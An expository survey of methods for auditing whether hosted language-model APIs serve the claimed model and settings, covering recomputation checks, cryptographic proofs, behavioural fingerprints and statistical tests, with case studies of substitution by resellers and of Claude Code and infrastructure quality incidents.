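In the three-word example, "cat", "ball" and "car" had scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Suppose T is 1 and the seed gives noise of −0.30, 0.68 and 0.20. The verifier's totals are 1.70, 1.68 and 0.30, so the output should be "cat". If the provider's GPU rounds differently and gets 1.69 for "cat" and 1.70 for "ball", the provider returns "ball" and d is only 0.02. If the provider had returned "car", d would be 1.40, far more than rounding could explain.

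To set a threshold, the verifier measures the average divergence of honest runs. Suppose trusted runs on the provider's type of GPU mismatch on 2% of tokens, with d = 0.05 each time, so the average is 0.001 per token. Fewer than 1% of honest 1,000-token batches will then have more than 32 mismatches by chance. Since 32 mismatches give an average of 0.0016, flagging only batches above 0.0016 keeps the false-alarm rate below 1%.

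Suppose a 4-bit copy mismatches on 5% of tokens, with d = 0.10 each time. Its average d over all tokens is 0.005, so the check flags nearly every batch. With only 100 tokens per batch, the threshold would have to rise to 0.003 to keep false alarms below 1%, and the check would catch about 74% of the 4-bit batches.

The threshold also has to allow for differences in hardware. If an honest provider with another type of GPU mismatches on 4% of tokens, again with d = 0.05, its average is 0.002, and the 0.0016 threshold would flag nearly 90% of its 1,000-token batches. Calibrating on both types of GPU avoids this by raising the threshold, but that makes small changes harder to detect.

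Karvonen and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested three models with about a million tokens per configuration. Token-DiFR separated 4-bit models from correctly served ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that intermediate results were stored in 8 bits. For a Qwen model, the standard score reliably detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the verifier's hardware and software matched the provider's, but not when the team pooled correctly served runs from different GPUs.

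They also left one honest implementation out of the main calibration for that model because its results differed from the reference about as much as those from 8-bit storage did. Whether that implementation is acceptable depends on which settings the identity claim permits, so no statistical rule could determine it.

Token-DiFR requires the provider to accept a seed and disclose its sampling method. Greedy decoding needs no seed, so customers can already use it to spot-check hosts of open models, but the result doesn't cover requests at nonzero temperatures. The verifier also needs the weights, so customers of a closed model can't use Token-DiFR.

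*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (2026), which discusses a similar check by re-execution, notes that a match within a tolerance shows consistency, not provenance. Tying an output to a particular run requires an attestation.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets someone without the weights check that particular weights produced an answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then issues a proof for each answer.

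Checking a proof can take far less work than repeating the computation. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. The verifier can pick a random vector r and check whether A(Br) equals Cr. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 2), then C should have rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). With r = (1, 5), both sides equal (24, 50). If the provider had changed the 8 to a 9, Cr would be (24, 55) and the check would fail. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about a thousand times fewer steps than multiplying them again. Proof systems apply related random checks to the whole computation.

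Most of these systems need exact arithmetic, which ordinary inference doesn't provide. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore converts the model to a version that uses only integers and fixes every rounding step in advance. On one GPU, proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Across the models tested, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens, and Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on one processor core. The proof reveals some intermediate values, so Sable suits open models.

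The integer version differs from the original 16-bit model. Their most likely next tokens matched at 86.3% of positions in a test text. Two other Qwen models lost less than two percentage points on MMLU and on a set of maths problems after conversion. Sable can therefore prove the same-computation claim only for the integer version, and only if the provider serves that version. An auditor who wants the 16-bit model has to decide whether the difference is acceptable.

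Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which hides the weights and so could work for closed models. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives results for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes, after which the system processed about 110 tokens per second on one GPU, at 72 to 94 times the cost of ordinary inference per GPU. A proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 MB and took about 17 seconds to check. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match.

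FlashProve proves less about each answer than Sable does. Solberg explains that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given text, and that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. Sable covers every generated token, the sampling and where the answer stops.

Checking only parts of the computation takes much less time than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its sampling method with zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the whole computation. zkLLM took 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B. The sampling method committed to the computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then revealed selected values for checking, but it gives a weaker guarantee.

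A proof of the model's arithmetic can leave out much of the service. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing zero-knowledge systems (ones that hide private data such as weights) prove only a single run of the model, not the rest of the pipeline or the results of tool calls. Song tries to cover more by having the provider also commit to its hidden prompts, number formats and sampling rule. The provider keeps its ordinary inference software. The proof checks randomly selected operations, each against its own rounding tolerance. Every check starts from the inputs the service actually used, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer.

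By default, Song's proof guarantees only that less than half of the computational work fell outside the tolerance. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving take 6.6 times as much work. In the main demonstration so far, a proof for a small model, with 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds on a GPU in a mode that uses fewer samples.

### How well the argument for hardware holds up

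In Cai and colleagues' tests, the text of the answers gave almost no sign of 8-bit quantisation. But they were too pessimistic about checking answers by recomputing them. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. If each token independently had a 98% chance of matching, a 500-token answer would match throughout with a probability of 0.98^500, or about 0.004%. Even an honest host would therefore almost always fail a comparison of whole answers, but comparing tokens one at a time can work well. If the weights are open and the provider shares the seed, an auditor can do this without special hardware.

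The case for hardware is much stronger for closed models, because customers can't recompute the answers and FlashProve needs at least 72 times the resources of ordinary inference. The TEE test showed a performance loss of only 3% to 15%. Some customers won't trust the chip maker, though. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording network traffic instead and recomputing random samples on isolated machines. That would require far more access to the provider's data centre than a customer normally has.

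All these methods need the provider's cooperation, except for spot checks of open models with greedy decoding. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that hosted services generally don't give auditors the access that activation records and TEEs require. According to noze, the evidence companies can show an auditor today is a log, and Amazon's Bedrock doesn't log invocations unless the customer turns logging on. A log is the provider's own account of what it ran, so an auditor who gets nothing more has to test the model's answers.

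## Testing behaviour

Behavioural checks require only the ability to send requests and read the replies, which every customer has. They range in strength from asking a model its name to scoring hundreds of replies against a trusted copy of the model.

### Asking a model its name

A language model can't inspect its own weights, so when someone asks what it is, it outputs whatever name its training made likely. If the developer didn't train it to output the correct name, it may output one that was common in its training text.

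Li, Zhuang and colleagues tested 27 models in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) and found that seven misstated their identity. They also collected earlier reports of OpenAI's GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3 and Google's Gemini Pro claiming, when asked in Chinese, to be Baidu's Wenxin. The models that gave a wrong name did not otherwise write like the models they named, so the team attributed the errors to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently, rather than to copying.

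Newer models still misidentify themselves when the question is indirect. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, hid questions about identity inside stories, puzzles and pictures, and held 90 or 120 conversations with each of 16 models. Depending on the model, between 0% and 82% of conversations included a plainly wrong identity. The rate was 61% for Kimi K2.5 and 11% for its successor, K2.6. Krishna and Jain say models do adequately when asked directly, so these rates don't apply to direct questions. They reached the models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many hosts, and assumed that the hosts served the right models.

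A correct answer when a model is asked its name is also weak evidence of its identity, because a 4-bit copy or a fine-tune will usually give the original's name, and a provider can put any name in the system prompt. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* notes that asking a model its name doesn't reveal its size, version or quantisation.

### Benchmark scores

An auditor can also run a benchmark on the service and compare the score with the real model's, but different models can get similar scores. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, suspected that a reseller offering OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was really serving Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, so they tested both. On GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% and Qwen scored 42.9%, a difference of three or four questions. On the AIME, a mathematics competition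 with 30 problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4% and Qwen scored 3.3%, or about four correct answers against one, which would not be conclusive in a single run.

Quantised copies are even harder to tell apart by benchmark score, as the 0.4-point difference between Llama 3 70B and its 8-bit copy showed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, point out two further weaknesses. Benchmark monitoring usually uses greedy decoding, although many customers use sampling. Scores also don't distinguish between kinds of wrong answer. For example, two versions of Llama 3.1 8B both solved fewer than 10% of a set of programming problems, but one wrote faulty code and the other wrote gibberish.

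### Single-token probes

Auditors can learn more from fewer requests by choosing questions that models answer differently. *One Token Is Enough* asks for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, a colour, a city or the result of a coin flip. Models favour some answers over others, and these preferences differ between models. When asked 30 times for a number, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

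The full set has ten tasks in four languages, or 40 questions. The auditor asks each question many times and compares the frequencies of the answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y P(y) log₂(P(y) / M(y)) + ½ Σ_y Q(y) log₂(Q(y) / M(y))

P(y) and Q(y) are how often the reference and the suspect give answer y, as fractions of their answers, and M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two models have no answers in common. If one model's coin flips come up heads 90% of the time and another's 50%, the divergence is 0.15.

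Across 165 models, two halves of one model's answers were typically 0.14 apart and the answers of two different models were 0.46 apart. With the threshold set so that false alarms and misses were equally common, each occurred 7.3% of the time. Using only eight of the questions, which takes about 120 requests, raised both rates to 10.6%.

These false-alarm rates come from comparing a service with itself. An auditor has to compare one host with another, and honest hosts also differ. When two hosts offered the same model, their answers were typically 0.23 apart. Ten of 34 such pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Some of those hosts may have substituted another model, but others may have run the right one with different software or precision.

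The same frequencies give some evidence of descent. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was only 0.141 from an open Qwen model, about as close as a model is to itself. But Nvidia's further-trained version of Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, so this check can miss a model's ancestry after heavy retraining. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), which uses token probabilities, had a similar difficulty. It ranked the true base model in the top two for all five distilled models tested, but first for only one.

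### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about facts near the limit of a model's knowledge. Almost all models give the same answers about common facts, while a single model's answers about very obscure ones change from one attempt to the next. Between these are questions that a model answers consistently, sometimes wrongly, and that other models often answer differently. The auditor checks only whether the suspect model gives the same answers as the reference model, so the answers need not be correct.

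The auditor has the reference model generate questions about obscure facts with numerical answers. The auditor keeps those the model answers consistently under different prompts and settings, then asks them all again to measure how often its answers still change. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, changed its answer on about 3 of 224 questions, or 1.3%. Because three changes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, the method uses a cautious upper limit (the 99% Clopper–Pearson bound) of about 4.4%. It then flags a service if the chance of getting at least that many mismatches at this rate is below 5%, which for 224 answers means 16 or more mismatches.

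The team tested 16 models on OpenRouter and considered every case of replacing a model with another from the same price tier or a cheaper one. The check detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons where the model had not been replaced. With only 16 such comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%, but 28 later ones, on a larger pool that included newer models, also produced no false alarms. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about 67 cents. Auditors can also generate new questions in private.

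Fang and colleagues tried the check on 28 endpoints at six relays. It flagged seven endpoints, six of which claimed to serve a Claude model. Seven relays sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The check flagged the cheaper offer at five of them and the more expensive offer at one.

A check that tolerates different prompts and settings suits a customer who wants to know which model is running. A regulator who has approved a model under one configuration may need a check that reacts to such changes. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that asks models to write random sequences of two words, such as "car" and "sun". It converts each sequence into bits and computes 57 statistics, over half of them standard tests of randomness, which a classifier compares with those of known configurations. The team prepared 237 configurations of 25 models, with different temperatures,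 system prompts and quantisation. From 32 replies, the classifier identified the right configuration 77% of the time. LLMmap, an earlier method that identifies models from their replies to a fixed set of crafted questions, reached at most 33% after the team adapted it to the task.

The classifier did much worse on configurations it had not seen before. When these made up 10% of the test, it recognised 41% of them as new, and only 23% of what it labelled new was new. It would therefore mistake a provider's unannounced change for a known configuration more often than it would identify the change as new.

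Providers can also imitate behavioural fingerprints, so a match is not proof of identity.

### Model Equality Testing

A probe covers a narrow slice of behaviour, and a customer may care more about whether a service answers ordinary requests as the reference does. Gao and colleagues' method, Model Equality Testing, compares two sets of replies to the same prompts. It uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which for a single prompt is

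MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two replies from the reference, z and z′ are two from the suspect, and E is the average over all such pairs. The function k counts the positions where two replies have the same token or character. The statistic is large if replies resemble others from the same source more than those from the other source.

Suppose the reference's two replies are "the red cat" and "the red dog", and the suspect's are "a blue cat" and "a blue dog". Compared word by word, the reference's replies match in two places, and so do the suspect's. The four comparisons between reference and suspect give 1, 0, 0 and 1 matches, an average of 0.5, so the estimate is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If the suspect had given the same two replies as the reference, that average would be 2.5 and the estimate would be −1. (The true distance is never negative, but an estimate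 from a few replies can be.)

To check whether a value could be due to chance, the auditor pools the replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the statistic. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a value at least as large as the original, the test flags the service.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each the opening of a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten replies per prompt from each side of the comparison. The test's median power was 77.4% against a range of changes that included 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. When the model was replaced with another, the power was 100% except between members of the Llama family. The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, although the prompts were unrelated to code.

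The audit of Llama endpoints mentioned earlier used this method. It covered 31 endpoints from nine companies in summer 2024, and 11 of the endpoints failed. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to the tools a model calls.

### The rank-based uniformity test

A dishonest provider could notice the same prompt arriving ten times and route those requests to the genuine model. The rank-based uniformity test sends each prompt only once, but the auditor needs the claimed model's weights to run a local copy, which has to answer every prompt 100 times.

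The auditor scores each reply by how far down the claimed model's list of likely tokens its words fall, averaging the logarithm of each token's position. The service's reply then gets a rank among the m local replies to the same prompt:

r = (number of lower local scores + U × number of equal scores) / m

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the same model under the same settings, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that. With the n ranks sorted from r₁ to rₙ, it is

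ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

For four prompts, ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give ω² = 0.02, which is below the 5% cutoff of roughly 0.45. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is above the cutoff because the service's words are consistently less likely than the reference's.

The paper's experiments used 100 prompts from real conversations and cut replies off at 30 tokens. The test's score is its power, or chance of detecting a substitution, averaged over all substitution rates from 0% to 100% of requests. It scored 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit copies of three small models, and 0.05 to 0.13 against 8-bit copies. A test that ignored the replies and flagged 5% of services at random would score 0.05, so the test effectively failed to detect two of the three 8-bit copies. With the same number of requests, MMD did worse than this test on all three 4-bit copies and little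 better on the 8-bit ones.

On live services, the two tests mostly agreed. Both flagged the versions of Llama 3.2 3B at two hosts in more than 94% of trials. But for a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, MMD flagged every trial and the rank test flagged 19%. The service had dropped the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one place and distorted MMD's position-by-position comparison. After the researchers restored the space, MMD flagged 21% of trials.

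### Allowing for honest settings

An honest provider may also choose another temperature or add a system prompt. Fang and colleagues tested how such choices affect existing checks by running each of five models in six set-ups, such as a customer-support assistant and a medical assistant. All 30 combinations served the right model, but Model Equality Testing flagged 29 and LLMmap flagged 19. Fang's own method flagged none. Fang's team adapted the other two methods itself, so the inventors of those methods might have got better results.

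An auditor can reduce such false alarms by testing the composite null introduced earlier, which covers every permitted setting, and flagging the endpoint only if its replies fit none of them. Gao and colleagues did this with two settings in their 2024 audit, flagging an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit references. If the provider used 16-bit weights, the comparison with the 16-bit reference would wrongly reject the endpoint at most 1% of the time. A flag requires both comparisons to reject, so the overall false-alarm rate can't be higher than that.

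The price is power, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Each setting that the auditor adds gives a substitute another chance to resemble something permitted.

### How API-TAIL works

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to make such testing less demanding. Their method is meant to catch providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. They reason that a legitimate change of settings shifts all the replies together, while partial substitution adds individual replies that are unusual for the claimed model. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights and one reply to each of about 200 ordinary prompts, but not the seeds or activation records used by methods that depend on the provider's cooperation.

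The first step scores each reply. The auditor runs the claimed model over the finished text, which gives the probability of every possible token at each position t. The surprisal s_t is minus the logarithm of the probability of the token that actually appears there. If the model were sampling at temperature T, the surprisal at that position would have a known average, H_t, and a known variance, σ_t². The reply's score is

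z(T) = Σ_t (s_t(T) − H_t(T)) / √(Σ_t σ_t²(T))

In the three-word example at T = 1, "cat", "ball" and "car" have surprisals of 0.42, 1.42 and 2.32, with an average of 0.85 and a variance of 0.41. Suppose a reply has ten tokens and the model gives these probabilities at every step. A reply with seven "cat", two "ball" and one "car" is about what the model would write, and its z is −0.2. A reply with three "cat", two "ball" and five "car" has a z of 3.5 because it contains far too many unlikely words.

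At T = 2 the second reply would score only 2.0, since a higher temperature makes unlikely words more common. An honest provider that used a high temperature would therefore look suspicious to an auditor who assumed T = 1. The second step deals with this by fitting one temperature to the whole batch. The auditor tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the total of the scores closest to zero:

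T̂ = the T that minimises |Σ_r z_r(T)|

where r runs over the replies. A few substituted replies hardly move this value. When the researchers replaced 10% of a batch of short replies generated at a temperature of 0.5, the fitted temperature rose from 0.50 to 0.57.

The third step counts the replies that still score above 3. Call this number K. If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, an honest batch of 200 would contain 0.27 such replies on average. Real honest batches can contain several, because some permitted settings distort the text in ways that no temperature can reproduce. The auditor therefore generates replies with a local copy of the model under each permitted setting c, simulates 2,000 honest audits from them, and finds the count that 95% of those audits don't exceed. The threshold is the largest of these counts:

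τ = max_c q₀.₉₅(K | c)

The check flags an endpoint if K is greater than τ. Under any permitted setting, this should cause false alarms at most about 5% of the time, though real endpoints may use settings the auditor didn't think of.

### False alarms and detection rates

Mei and colleagues tested the method on two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, using 143,955 responses. They judged 26 endpoints on OpenRouter to be ordinary and honest, based on what the hosts disclosed and a short test of whether they obeyed the temperature setting. Wrongly including a cheating host could only make the method look worse, because flags on it would count as false alarms. The short replies had at most 30 tokens and a requested temperature of 0.5, while the long ones had up to 400 tokens and used the host's default settings.

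| | Qwen, short | Qwen, long | Gemma, short | Gemma, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted settings | 18 | 19 | 16 | 18 |
| Threshold τ, out of 200 replies | 7 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Highest false-alarm rate on any ordinary endpoint | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.069 |

The highest rate was 0.069, within the limit of 0.10 the team had set for every endpoint. The team analysed ten unusual endpoints separately. The check usually flagged one that had its own system prompt, but it passed those with 4-bit weights when replies were short.

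To measure power, the researchers mixed real replies from substitute models with replies they generated from the claimed model. The next table shows the power for 200 requests, 10% of which went to the substitute.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
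| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. The other three all involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised power from 0.33 to 0.62 in one of these and from 0.42 to 0.71 in another, but in the third it stayed at 0.00. Even when a quarter of the requests went to that third deployment, power never exceeded 0.07. The same release from an outside host was much easier to detect, so the substitute's settings matter as well as its weights. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The developer's settings may make the long replies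 more predictable, which would make detection harder because the method counts only unusually surprising replies.

The power figures also depend on how the researchers made the mixtures. They generated the claimed model's replies under one default setting, but a dishonest provider might use another.

### What the composite null costs

The composite null makes substitutes harder to detect because it requires thresholds of 5 to 8. Suppose that a substitute answers 10% of 200 requests and that 30% of its replies score above 3. About six replies will then score above 3, ignoring any from the genuine model. With a threshold of 7, the check would flag the service about 25% of the time, compared with about 94% if the auditor had to allow for only one setting and could use a threshold of 2.

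Leaving a legitimate setting out of the permitted set can cause false alarms. Many hosts apply penalties that make a model less likely to reuse tokens, and Mei and colleagues had earlier found that the developer's own endpoint for Qwen applies one. When they removed the five settings with penalties from the permitted set, the false-alarm rate on that endpoint rose from 0.035 to 0.269 for short replies, so an auditor would have wrongly accused the developer of substitution in more than a quarter of those audits.

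Fitting the temperature keeps the thresholds from rising further. Without fitting, the threshold has to cover every permitted temperature, and power against the main substitute fell to zero in three of the four panels. Maximum likelihood, the usual method for fitting a temperature, gives more weight to replies with more uncertain wording. It raised the threshold for long Qwen replies from 5 to 10 and cut power from 0.69 to 0.06. The auditor also needs the probabilities of all tokens, because the informative ones are often very unlikely. Using only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, the number many services report, cut power from 0.69 to 0.08.

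The team also calibrated the rank-based uniformity test and Model Equality Testing on the same permitted settings. Neither detected any 10% substitution by the main substitutes in short replies. Model Equality Testing had only two replies per prompt in this comparison, but it also scored zero in a separate trial with ten. These results again come from one team's adaptations of its rivals' methods, but they suggest that much of the power those tests showed in their original papers depended on knowing the provider's settings.

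### The audit of unofficial resellers

Zhang and colleagues audited services that had given their customers no such information. They identified 17 unofficial resellers, which they call shadow APIs, used in 187 research papers. These services sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without the developers' permission, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. The team tested eight models at each of three resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints. It chose the three for their popularity, accessibility and range of models, so the results can't be extended to the other 14.

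LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a model other than the one advertised. Seven of the 11 matched another model from the same developer. Some of these would make little sense as fraud, since one reseller's GPT-5-mini matched the more expensive GPT-5. The other four matched models from different developers. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5, for example, most closely matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with only 9 billion weights. But their AIME scores were at most 7.8 points below the official GPT-5's, and a model that small should have done far worse. Either LLMmap was wrong or the resellers sent the hard questions to a different model.

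The number of false alarms among the 11 failures depends on which study's error rate applies. Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints whose models they knew, and LLMmap wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. Fang and colleagues found that it flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints. At that rate, seven or eight of 24 honest endpoints would fail. However, Model Equality Testing gives some independent support for the failures. It flagged 11 of the 24 endpoints on the AIME problems, and ten of those had also failed the fingerprint test. This overlap makes chance an unlikely explanation for most of the failures, but it doesn't establish substitution, because a hidden system prompt could trigger both checks.

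All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model in the fingerprint test but did much worse than the official service on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. The official service answered 83.8% correctly, and the resellers' versions answered about 37% correctly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but saved money by cutting back the reasoning it does before answering.

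## Same weights, different behaviour

If the resellers of Gemini 2.5 Flash did cut back its reasoning, their services failed a behavioural check despite running the right weights. Outsiders can seldom confirm such cases, because they rarely know which weights a service is running. The best evidence comes from developers who investigated their own services and from researchers who ran one set of weights on several serving stacks.

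### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sends a developer's request to a Claude model together with a system prompt, the earlier conversation and a list of tools. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that the tool had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The company reports that the changes did not affect its API, through which other software reaches the models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the weights stayed the same.

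| Change | In force | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Slightly worse results in Anthropic's own tests |
| Bug that erased earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool; no published measurement |
| System-prompt line limiting length | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3% drop on one evaluation, for both Opus models |

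Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort was a little worse and much faster on most tasks, so the company knew about the loss in quality but misjudged how much users would mind. It added notices explaining how to switch back to high effort, but most users kept the medium default.

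The second change was meant to make sessions cheaper to resume after a break of more than an hour by clearing the model's old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. The model therefore kept editing code without a record of why it had made its earlier edits. The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and staff use, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had sat idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

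The third change was a system prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when its engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations.

A three-percentage-point drop in accuracy is easy to miss. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly before a change and 67% after it, an auditor would need about 3,800 questions per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes separate questions for each version and a 5% false-alarm rate.

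The result would also have depended on where the auditor tested. Requests sent straight to the API, with the auditor's own prompt and effort setting, would have shown nothing wrong. The same requests through Claude Code could have revealed the lower effort or the new prompt line, but a short, fresh session would have missed the bug that erased reasoning. A customer who uses a model through a product therefore has to test it through that product.

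Investigations of this kind don't always find a clear cause. In October 2025, OpenAI looked into similar complaints about its programming tool, Codex. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that the team blamed several smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour rather than one large fault. It linked some of these to compaction, a feature that condenses long conversations.

### Routing and hardware faults in 2025

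Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes an earlier set of complaints about Claude to three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that runs the model.

The first began on 5 August 2025, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 were misrouted to servers configured for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). About 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected until 29 August, when a routine change in load balancing made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same servers as the first, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached the model through other companies, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on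 Google's Vertex AI.

The second fault began on 25 August, on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault was in token selection. New sampling code exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and the bug sometimes made it drop the most likely one. In the three-word example, that would remove "cat" and leave "ball" with a probability of 0.71 and "car" with 0.29, even though the weights and scores were correct. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5, and InfoQ's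 *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it lasted almost two weeks in that model. Anthropic gave the share of affected requests only for the routing fault.

Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company opened an incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the first fault began. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. With the compiler bug, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

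### How prompt changes differ from routing and hardware faults

A new system prompt affects every request sent through a product. It tends to shift all the replies in the same direction from a particular date, and anyone who has the prompt can reproduce the shift. A routing fault affects only some requests, which are clustered in particular conversations. The hardware faults caused scattered errors in otherwise normal replies, and only on one kind of chip.

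These patterns affect how an auditor should collect replies. At the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, an audit of 200 separate conversations would have had a 20% chance of including no misrouted requests. At the 16% peak, it would have included about 32. If the auditor had sent all 200 requests in one conversation, nearly all or nearly none would have gone to the wrong server. An auditor therefore needs many short conversations to find a routing fault. To find the bug that erased Claude Code's reasoning, the auditor would have needed a long conversation with a break in the middle.

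*API-TAIL* counts individually unusual replies, so a hardware fault that put Thai characters into English answers could register as partial substitution, even though no other model had answered.

The check also can't always distinguish a changed system prompt from a changed model. It flagged one Qwen3.8-27B endpoint, whose host openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, compared with at most 6.9% for ordinary endpoints. The permitted settings already included a default system prompt, but allowing for that prompt evidently doesn't account for all others. An auditor who knew the host's prompt could add it to the permitted set and recalibrate. Without it, the auditor can't tell from the flag whether the host changed the prompt or the model.

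### Inference software with the weights held fixed

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, tested how much the inference software alone can change a model's results. They ran five open models, with 4 to 30 billion weights, on five popular inference programs and on a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers library. Every run used 16-bit weights, the same GPU and greedy decoding. They also applied each model's prompt template themselves, so that the programs could not apply different ones.

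The table gives scores for four of the models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Ollama is a program for running models on one's own computer.

| Model | Reference | Ollama | Gap between best and worst program, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.5% | 61.9% | 16.6 |
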